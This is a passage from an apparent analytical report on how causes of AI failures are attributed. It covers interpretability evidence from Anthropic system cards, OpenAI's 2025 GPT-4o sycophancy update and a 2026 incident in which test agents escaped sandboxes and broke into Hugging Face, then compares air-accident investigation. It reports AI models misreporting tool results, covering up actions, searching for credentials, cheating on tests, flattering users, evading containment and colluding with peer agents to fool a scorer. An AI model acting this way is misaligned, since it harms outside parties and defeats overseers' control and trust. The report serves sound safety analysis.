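Suppose the model normally takes a destructive action 20% of the time. If adding a "relaxed" vector raises this to 30% and subtracting it lowers it to 10%, the effect is 20 percentage points. The effect is also 20 points if adding the vector changes nothing and subtracting it lowers the rate to zero. Neither result shows how many destructive actions the model would have avoided if the vector had stayed at the level typical of harmless transcripts. The researchers also chose vectors they expected to matter. The experiment therefore shows that these vectors can influence destructive actions, but not what share of those actions they explain.

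### Features that both promote and suppress an action

The researchers also steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the session where the model searched for credentials. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered looking in the supervisor's memory and tried ordinary methods instead. Adding it also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, moderately increasing such a feature made a misaligned action more common, while a larger increase led to refusals.

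Anthropic believes that these features represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. On this account, a feature makes the idea more available at low strength, and the judgement triggers a refusal at high strength. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Each of these three has a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. That is probably more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't show that a negative judgement causes the refusals. A strong push towards "unsafe code" might instead resemble a request for unsafe code, which the model has learned to refuse.

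Whichever explanation is right, "this feature caused it" becomes an incomplete statement. The invented numbers below show why.

| Strength of the feature | Rate of the unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 2% |

If p(s) is the rate of the action at strength s, the effect of having strength b instead of strength a is

effect = p(b) − p(a)

Suppose the feature had a strength of 4 when the model misbehaved, and that this made the action 15 percentage points more likely than at a strength of 0 but 15 points less likely than at a strength of 2. An investigator could truthfully say that the feature promoted the action or that it suppressed it, depending on the comparison. A complete finding would include the prompt, both strengths and the change in how often the model took the action.

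A developer who removed the feature would reduce the action in this example, but might also remove the model's means of refusing when the feature is strong. During training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which features for concerning behaviour were unusually active. This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading, but high activation could come before either a violation or a refusal.

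### Changes during training and the wording of causes

The researchers gave the same truncated transcripts to the pretrained model and the final one to find out what training had contributed. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most, while concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly. They mostly failed to connect these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training.

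If a feature's strength doubles from 1 to 2 but the effect of each unit falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.2 even though it has become more active. Ranking features by how much they increased, as OpenAI did to find the toxic persona, could therefore lead researchers to the wrong ones.

The researchers had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that some of the changes may be best explained by training examples that rewarded very similar actions, rather than by a general internal mechanism. A textual match doesn't prove that an example caused the behaviour, but the developer can remove that example and retest.

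Neither card gives a coverage fraction for any of these cases. Anthropic reports that the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error stayed stable across versions of Opus 4.6, but does not report its size. The cards do contain hedges and, in most cases, some indication of what remains uncertain.

| Case | How Anthropic words the cause | Acknowledged remainder or rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer thrashing | A wrong label "seems to have set up a conflict" | Memorised sequences other than answers (added in April) |
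| Misreported tool result | The evidence "suggests" attention to an earlier answer | Intent to deceive, which Anthropic rejects |
| Search for credentials | "We speculate" that the goal outweighed the risk | No clear evidence that the model knew the search was wrong |
| Cover-ups | Active features suggest an insincere excuse | A plausible innocent reason for the self-deleting code |
| Destructive actions | Positive emotions "exert a positive causal effect" | None, though the reason for the effect is only a suspicion |
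| Changes during training | "Difficult to pinpoint" in particular representations | No general mechanism found |

Anthropic uses its most confident wording for the steering experiments, which is reasonable because they intervened on the model. But the claim is about the likelihood of destructive actions across many continuations, and it does not identify the cause of any one deletion.

### Emotions or situations

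Within weeks, Peiris (2026), writing from outside Anthropic, offered a rival reading of the Mythos Preview evidence in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* Peiris asks whether the emotion vectors measure something that drives the model's behaviour or something merely correlated with it. If they measure a driver, a representation of desperation makes the model take extreme measures. The alternative is that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left, and the "desperate" vector picks up part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language.

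Steering experiments alone cannot easily distinguish between these views. If the direction for "few options left" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "desperate" vector, adding 10 units of "desperate" also adds 6 units of "few options left". The model's behaviour may then change even if the model does not use the rest of the vector.

Peiris points to an apparent conflict within the card. Negative emotions reduced destructive actions, but when Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, the "desperate" vector sometimes rose before it cheated. In one example, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The vector rose as the attempts failed and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this sequence fits changes in the model's situation better than changes in its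 emotions. Peiris also argues that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" a personality trait, yet adding either vector had the same effect.

These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. Different emotions could lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Peiris replies that this makes the emotional account hard to falsify, but so is the situational account, since one can usually think of a suitable situation after seeing the result. Under Anthropic's explanation of the destructive actions, paranoia and perfectionism could also have the same effect, because both could make the model think for longer.

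Anthropic analysed the two cover-ups with sparse autoencoder features and a text-generating tool like the activation oracle, but did not report emotion vectors for them. For the failed tasks, it reported emotion vectors but no autoencoder features. The most useful part of the paper is Peiris's proposal to measure both emotion vectors and autoencoder features in both sets of transcripts. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss that kind of misbehaviour. This result would not prove the situational account, and Peiris acknowledges that finding the right representation would take further interventions.

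### Computation outside verbalizable representations

Much of Anthropic's evidence consists of words attached to activations, so it matters how much of a model's computation words can capture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this at Anthropic, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Their experiment on swapping concepts appeared earlier, in the discussion of variance.) They looked for directions that make the model more likely to write a particular token, either immediately or later in the text. To find them, they calculated

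J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is an activation at some layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one, and E is an average over token positions in 1,000 prompts. The derivative measures how much a small change in h alters h_final. Combining J with the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers use "J-space" to mean everything that a small number of these directions (typically up to 25) can represent together.

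The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, after the researchers subtracted what random directions would explain. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity. Like FVU, this is a share of variance, not of computation. The rest of the variance is not necessarily unexplained, since sparse autoencoders have features for some of it.

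When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's ten most active directions at each token, over a range of layers, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on problems requiring several silent steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. In another experiment, they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage. The model named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

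The researchers warn that misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space if the model had practised it enough. An investigator who read only the words in the J-space could miss a harmful habit, just as they would miss whatever kept the model writing in Spanish.

They also describe an episode in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, much as it had with 491. The word "secret" became prominent as soon as the wrong output appeared, before the model had replied. If the same was true in the 491 case, the model may have represented concealment earlier than the February explanation suggests. But the system prompt had described tool calls as private, which could explain the word. The word's presence also doesn't show that it influenced the reply.

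Gurnee and colleagues ran a causal test in a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When they removed the model's directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which it stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They call awareness of the test "one causal contributor" to the model's good behaviour, and note that it usually refused to blackmail anyone even without that awareness. This wording is precise because they support it with an intervention and an effect size, and state its limit.

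### What outsiders can check

Anthropic selected the episodes, built the tools and judged the explanations in both cards. It has an interest in benign explanations, such as the one for the misreported tool result, but it also published the cover-ups and corrected its account of answer thrashing. Outside organisations tested Opus 4.6 before its release, but they mainly examined its behaviour. Anthropic reports in the card that one of them, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

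Not every card includes an investigation of this kind. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, lists no section on model internals comparable to the one for Mythos Preview, though the summary mentions that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's largest models, which may explain why its card gives less attention to internals.

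Outsiders can check whether the published findings are consistent with one another, as Peiris did, and they can try the methods on open models. Anthropic released code for finding J-space directions, along with an online demonstration on open models. *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example. Such work can show that a method is sound, but it can't confirm what happened inside Claude.

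The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before Anthropic published the J-space paper, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. An independent investigator of a model failure would need similar access, including the right to request particular experiments. They might ask Anthropic to switch off the "say 48" feature, measure emotion vectors during the cover-ups, or hold the "relaxed" vector at its harmless level before a deletion. Anthropic could run all three experiments without releasing the model's weights.

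## How OpenAI explained the GPT-4o sycophancy update and the Hugging Face break-in

Most of Anthropic's cases came from its own tests, but OpenAI has twice had to explain a failure that affected people outside the company. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed each failure to several causes acting together.

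### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

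OpenAI first explained the sycophancy update on 29 April, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It gave close to a single cause, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Three days later it published a longer account with more causes.

During the last stage of training, several reward signals score each of the model's answers, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. In its simplest form, the total is

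reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

where each R is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. If flattery scores −1 on the main signal and +1 on user ratings, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give it a reward of −0.6, whereas weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give it a reward of 0.2.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations,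 but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Restoring the old model undid all the changes at once and brought back more balanced answers. The sycophancy would therefore not have occurred without the update, but the rollback doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

Other factors explain why OpenAI released the sycophantic model. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

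That missing evaluation also weakens the claim that the changes caused trouble only in combination. If nobody measured sycophancy when testing each change separately, a change that looked beneficial could have made the model sycophantic by itself. The ratings signal is the obvious candidate, because an agreeable model would also do well in tests that ask users which answers they like.

### Retraining with changes left out

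A developer could find out which changes mattered by retraining the model without some of them and measuring how sycophantic each version is. Testing every combination of n changes takes 2ⁿ versions, which is 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI named three kinds of change and mentioned others, so outsiders don't know n.

The invented numbers below illustrate what such a test could show. The main reward signal counteracts flattery with a strength of 1, each change adds a push towards flattery, and the model becomes sycophantic if the pushes total more than 1.

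| Pushes from ratings, memory and fresher data | Any one change alone | All except ratings | All except memory | All except fresher data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | Normal | Normal | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Normal | Sycophantic | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

All three sets of numbers fit OpenAI's description, because each change is harmless alone and the full update is sycophantic. If every push is 0.4, all three changes are but-for causes. If the ratings signal's push is 0.9 and the other two are 0.2 each, only the ratings signal is a but-for cause. If every push is 0.6, none of the changes is a but-for cause, because any two are enough to make the update sycophantic.

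OpenAI may already have had most of the versions it needed. The version with no changes is roughly the previous GPT-4o, and the version with all of them is the model it released. OpenAI also writes that it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may have had the versions with a single change too. If there were three changes, only the three versions that combine two of them would be missing. If there were four, ten of the sixteen versions would be missing.

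Some statistical designs need only half the combinations, but with four changes, a developer using such a design could not distinguish the effect of one change from a joint effect of the other three. This would be risky here because OpenAI suspected joint effects. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce somewhat different models, so a careful developer would train each version more than once. Training each of the sixteen versions three times would take 48 runs.

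Leaving out a reward signal could also mean more than one thing. OpenAI could remove the ratings signal and keep the other weights the same, or it could increase the other weights to compensate, which would also strengthen the main signal. The two runs could produce different results. Researchers face the same problem when they ablate a component and have to choose what to put in its place.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI reports no retraining results of this kind and doesn't mention examining the model's activations. The words "early assessment" and "may have" are appropriate because the evidence would not support a firmer finding about any single change.

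### Causes of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit a given security flaw in software. The models ran as agents, using tools and working for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to keep the agents off the internet.

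Some agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

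Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but using other denominators gives a very different impression. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The table compares the causes and contributing factors in the two reports.

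| Factor | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Training incentives | Training sometimes rewarded cheating, probing of the environment and improvised messaging | Outside the agreed scope |
| Design of the evaluation | Impossible tasks and long running times | Impossible tasks, large budgets, many agents running at once and a mistaken belief about scoring |
| Containment | Unknown flaws in a shared service, and controls that were too weak | Effectiveness of safeguards outside the agreed scope |
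| Messages between agents | Led agents away from their assigned goals | Spread discoveries and organised joint attempts to cheat |

METR's column has gaps because its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. The gaps are not evidence that training or containment mattered less. OpenAI had requested the question about whether ExploitGym contributed.

The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (A task that no model has solved may only be very hard. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's authors that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.)

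Impossible tasks and persistence are hard to separate, because an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to keep working. The agents to which OpenAI gave larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board, which suggests that running time mattered too.

To investigate training incentives, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of models in past training runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the main model, and that some of it had earned rewards. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were meant to collaborate.

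These trends fit OpenAI's explanation, but they could also arise because models become more capable during training, and more capable models find more ways to cheat. OpenAI could separate the two effects by retraining the model without rewarding the cheating, but it doesn't report having done this.

### Safeguards and agents as but-for causes

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances to intervene before July that OpenAI did not take. An internal team noticed the improvised messaging and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took down the shared service that agents had been misusing, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

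That repair was an accidental but-for test. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. They later used another unknown flaw in the same service. So neither the flaws OpenAI had just blocked nor the old board was necessary for the July break-in. Other routes took over, much as backup heads do in GPT-2. The shared service is more plausibly a but-for cause, because the agents depended on it for most of their messages and for their main route to the internet. But METR found a small amount of communication elsewhere, and some agents in training had reached outside sites by a different route in May.

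If several independent safeguards could each have stopped the attack, it succeeded only because all of them failed, and every failure was a but-for cause. Individual agents were usually not but-for causes, because 700 took part and removing one would rarely have changed the outcome. Even agents that made important discoveries may have been replaceable, since METR describes several cases in which different agents had the same idea independently.

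METR's analysis identified eleven of the agents that coordinated the attack as the most important. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell. This doesn't show that the coordinators were necessary, because many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that was useful for cheating.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. This is good evidence that the test conditions contributed to the break-in, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT's software and prompt would have prevented it. A hundredfold fall from 700 agents would still leave seven, and the attack began with exposed login details that one agent had found.

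Nobody has reported running the same agents without the message board, so its effect is harder to measure. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones together that they could not have reached alone, but acknowledges that coordination sometimes distracted them. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

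### What the agents were trying to find

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report gives a similar explanation. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether they had passed.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. Their instructions warned that they would fail if they used an unintended method. They inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the records of their work to check for one, so they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their mistaken belief about the evaluation was probably one of the causes of the attack.

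METR supports its conclusion about motive with an analysis of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read their records, including their written reasoning, and label the motives they expressed. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
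| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to support METR's conclusion. A second classification, in which GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each agent's primary motive, is better evidence. The label was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives often overlapped, because an agent could seek records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

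The sample also excludes agents that joined earlier and may have had other reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol is a questionable judge too, because it was one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The finding is plausible, particularly because the agents already had the answers, but the 60% figure is only a rough estimate.

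All of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote and did. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes examining the models' activations. METR could not run the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked away its weights after the incident.

### What internal evidence could have added

Researchers could have compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the update, as OpenAI later did for models that misbehaved after narrow fine-tuning. If they had found a direction that controlled flattery, they could have returned it to its old strength in the new model to see how much of the sycophancy depended on it.

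Measuring such a direction might also reveal contributions too small to change the model's behaviour. In the invented example, a single change never makes the model sycophantic, whether its push is 0.4 or 0.9. If the strength of the direction rose in proportion to the push, researchers could distinguish a push of 0.4 from one of 0.9 using only the models with one change each. They would still have to check that the pushes add up when changes are combined. They would also need the single-change models, because they could not tell from the released model alone which training change had strengthened the direction. No measurement of activations could explain why OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts.

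Researchers could run many useful experiments on the Hugging Face agents without looking inside the model. They could restart an agent from just before it read the board, remove the messages, and measure how often it still joined an attack in a simulated environment. Without retraining anything, they could also test all 16 combinations of impossible tasks, large budgets, messages and product safeguards, with each present or absent.

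Internal evidence would be most useful for checking the motives that agents wrote down. If an agent still joined the attack after researchers suppressed its representation of the scorer, its stated motive was probably not necessary for it to join. Researchers could also test whether agents represented messages from other agents as instructions to obey or as information. This work would be difficult because many of the records run to millions of tokens, and attribution graphs work best on short prompts.

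The two incidents also differ in where their causes combined. The changes to GPT-4o all acted through a single set of weights, so their combined effect could have come through one internal mechanism. In the Hugging Face case, the causes combined partly outside any model, in software flaws, messages and staff decisions, so no account of a model's activations could explain why an alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the test.

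Most of the 700 agents shared the same weights, so they were not independent causes, and a single tendency acquired in training could have influenced nearly all of them. Researchers would need to compare versions of the model from different stages of training to find such a tendency. METR wants outside experts to have this kind of access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has kept the research model's saved versions in restricted storage, so it could still allow such a study.

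## TWA Flight 800 and the naming of a cause with a part left unexplained

Air accident investigators often have to publish a finding before they can explain the full sequence of events. On the evening of 17 July 1996, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris as TWA Flight 800 broke apart over the Atlantic about 12 minutes after take-off. All 230 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, took four years to complete its report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean, Trans World Airlines Flight 800* (2000). The report's central finding was that a fuel tank had exploded, although the investigators could not establish what had ignited it.

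### Evidence for a fuel-tank explosion

The centre wing tank of a 747 lies between the wings. On this flight it was almost empty, so it contained mostly air and fuel vapour. The investigators considered whether the break-up started with a structural failure, a bomb or missile, or an explosion of that vapour.

The wreckage showed that the break-up began at the tank, because the first pieces to fall came from in and around it. A beam at the front of the tank had pivoted forwards and struck the structure ahead of it, leaving marks across most of its width. Pressure inside the tank must have pushed the beam forwards.

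The investigators then tested whether the vapour could have burned and produced enough pressure to break the beam. In flight tests that recreated the conditions, the vapour reached 101 to 127 °F, and in laboratory tests it burned at temperatures as low as 96.4 °F. Burning a similar mixture at the pressure of that altitude produced 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, more than the 20 to 25 at which the beam would fail. Explosions in the same kind of tank had also destroyed a Boeing 727 in 1989 and a 737 in 1990.

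The Village Voice's *Rubber Stamping Flight 800* objects that a flame doesn't always lead to an explosion, especially in a large tank with little fuel and uneven temperatures. This is a fair criticism of the temperature tests taken alone, but the damage to the beam is separate evidence that pressure built up inside the tank. The NTSB also had to rule out explosives before it could conclude that burning fuel had produced that pressure.

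### How the NTSB excluded a bomb, a missile and a structural failure

Each rival explanation had some evidence in its favour.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural failure | Minor corrosion and small fatigue cracks | No crack had grown enough to start a break-up, and the forward cargo door was still latched at impact |
| Bomb or missile | Traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage | No pitting, cratering or other blast damage on any recovered structure, and no blast injuries |
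| Missile | 258 of 736 witnesses reported a streak of light | No witness account matched the full sequence of lights that a missile strike would have produced |

The traces of explosives were the most awkward evidence. The NTSB never identified their source, but tests showed that such traces disappear after two days in sea water, and most of the wreckage had been under water for longer. The investigators thought military personnel, ships and vehicles could have contaminated the pieces during the recovery.

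Investigators recovered about 95% of the fuselage. They could rule out a bomb or missile, even though the missing part remained unexplained, because either would have damaged a large area and no gap was large enough to contain all of that damage. Among the parts that fell first, the largest gap was about one square foot. The percentage recovered would not have been enough by itself to exclude a bomb, because the bomb could have been in the missing 5%.

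### The unidentified ignition source

The investigators had much less success explaining the spark. They estimated that igniting the vapour at that altitude would have taken from 0.5 millijoules at 122 °F to 500 millijoules at 104 °F, and they compared this with the energy various sources could supply.

| Possible source | Energy estimate that the NTSB relied on |
|---|---|
| Static electricity on a metal clamp in the tank | 0.03 millijoules |
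| Radio transmitters outside the aircraft | Under 0.1 millijoules in the cabin, and far less on any wire |
| Interference from the aircraft's own wiring | 0.125 millijoules |
| Short circuit between damaged wires | About 400 millijoules transferred to the second wire |

Boeing's tests had produced some higher figures. In early laboratory tests, interference induced voltages in the gauge wiring that could have released an estimated 0.6 millijoules, just enough to ignite the vapour at 122 °F. The NTSB set this result aside because the tests did not accurately represent the voltage sources in a real aircraft. After two tank explosions in 1970, Boeing had also found that a single clamp could store up to 5 millijoules of static electricity, but that was at the faster fuel flow used for refuelling on the ground.

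The only wiring inside the tank belonged to the fuel gauge, and Boeing had designed it to release no more than 0.02 millijoules. If the gauge wiring ignited the vapour, a short circuit outside the tank must have put excess voltage on it, and something inside the tank must then have released the energy as a spark or heat.

Circumstantial evidence supported the short circuit. Much of the recovered wiring had cracked insulation, and investigators found metal shavings within two inches of the gauge wiring's route. The captain remarked on a "crazy" fuel-flow reading two and a half minutes before the explosion. The cockpit voice recorder showed two brief electrical anomalies in the last second of its recording, and the recovered fuel gauge read 640 pounds when the tank should have held about 300. The NTSB warned that these anomalies might not all have the same origin.

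The investigators had hardly any evidence about what happened inside the tank. They recovered only about four feet of its gauge wiring, and fire would probably have destroyed any marks left by a spark. Deposits of silver sulphide on the gauge's parts could have helped a spark to form, but nobody could show that they did. Computer models also failed to locate the point of ignition.

The case for the short circuit therefore depended heavily on eliminating other sources, which works only if investigators know what each source can do. After a 747 exploded near Madrid in 1976, the NTSB had rejected a part of the fuel gauge as the place where the fire started. In the TWA report, it acknowledged that what it had since learned about sulphide deposits might have warranted a different conclusion.

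### How the NTSB worded the gap

The NTSB (2000) gave the probable cause as an explosion of the tank "resulting from ignition of the flammable fuel/air mixture". It added that the ignition source "could not be determined with certainty", but that, "of the sources evaluated by the investigation", the most likely was a short circuit outside the tank. In a separate finding, it said it could not determine how or where the energy was released inside the tank.

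Loeb, who presented the staff's findings, made the same distinction. According to Lopez, he called the explosion "the inescapable conclusion" but said of the ignition scenario, "We cannot be certain that this occurred".

A source can be the "most likely of the sources evaluated" and still probably not be the cause. If the chance of a short circuit were 40% and four other sources each had a chance of 15%, the short circuit would be the most likely source, but there would be a 60% chance that the cause was one of the others. The NTSB gave no percentages, so readers cannot tell how much more likely it considered the short circuit than the other sources.

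The NTSB also listed two contributing factors. One was the principle, used in designing and certifying aircraft, that eliminating ignition sources was enough to prevent tank explosions. The other was the 747's design, which placed heat-producing equipment under the tank with no way to keep the heat out or make the vapour nonflammable.

The NTSB's labels "cause" and "contributing factor" don't rank the factors by how much the outcome depended on them. An explosion needs both flammable vapour and a spark (an AND arrangement), so the vapour's flammability was as much a but-for cause as the spark. If Boeing had kept the vapour from becoming flammable, no short circuit could have blown up the tank.

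### Contributing factors in Australian investigations

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) avoids the label "cause". In the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), Walker and Bills explain that lawyers associate the word with blame and that philosophers disagree about what it means. The ATSB's predecessor published a single cause for each accident until 1983, when a tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action. The predecessor then listed "significant factors" without which the accident would not have occurred. Investigators applied this test so strictly that they rarely listed anything except technical faults and crew actions.

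The ATSB now lists contributing factors instead. For factors close to the accident, its 66% threshold for "probably" is stricter than the 50% that civil courts require.

A factor also counts if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it, so investigators can judge one link at a time. Suppose that a shift roster left a ship's officer tired, that tiredness made the officer miss a turn, and that missing the turn put the ship aground. Investigators are 70% confident that each event depended on the one before. Every link passes, so the roster is a contributing factor. But the chance that all three links hold is

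0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

if each 70% assumes that the earlier links hold. An investigator who asked directly whether the ship would have run aground without the roster could report only a chance of about one in three. Walker and Bills call this the relative-to-occurrence approach, and they give the NTSB's probable cause as an example. They acknowledge that the ATSB's method accepts weaker connections to the accident as the chain gets longer. They consider this worthwhile because the remote factors are often the ones that an organisation can correct.

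Australia's aviation regulator objected to this standard of proof after the ATSB used it to investigate a fatal crash near Lockhart River in 2005. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that two independent assessments found most of the regulator's criticism unwarranted. The arithmetic is still a reason for caution, because a reader who sees the roster listed as a contributing factor may think it probably caused the grounding, which the investigators have not shown.

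The international rules allow either approach. Annex 13, which the UN's civil aviation agency ICAO publishes, defined causes in 2008 as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof" that led to the accident. It also asked for "both immediate and deeper systemic causes". Walker and Bills, who quote these passages, note that it gave little guidance on deciding whether something was a cause. That October, ICAO was due to consider a proposal to replace "causes" with "contributing factors".

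Under the ATSB's rules, the heat sources below TWA 800's tank would probably qualify as a contributing factor. The short circuit would qualify only if the investigators thought it more than 66% likely to have happened and to have led to the explosion. Otherwise, they could describe it under "other findings", which the ATSB uses for possible scenarios when the evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion.

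### Degree of responsibility

Neither agency measures how much the outcome depended on each factor. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way of doing so:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each of the six supporters. In a 1,001–0 vote, k is 500 and each voter's degree is 1/501.

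The definition also covers preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Suzy's degree is 1/2, because one change, Billy not throwing, makes her throw decisive. Billy's degree is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle.

The six winning voters in the 6–5 vote each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so their degrees add up to 6 and are not shares of the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that a degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, though it always lies between 0 and 1.

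Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, when people don't know all the facts. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each knew, his shot had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the prisoner.

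The 1/6 in the vote is small because the voters shared responsibility for the outcome, while the 1/10 in the firing squad is small because one marksman was entirely decisive and nobody could tell which. An investigator who has found no decisive mechanism in a model may be in either situation, and more evidence would reveal such a mechanism only if the case resembles the firing squad.

### A worked example with logits

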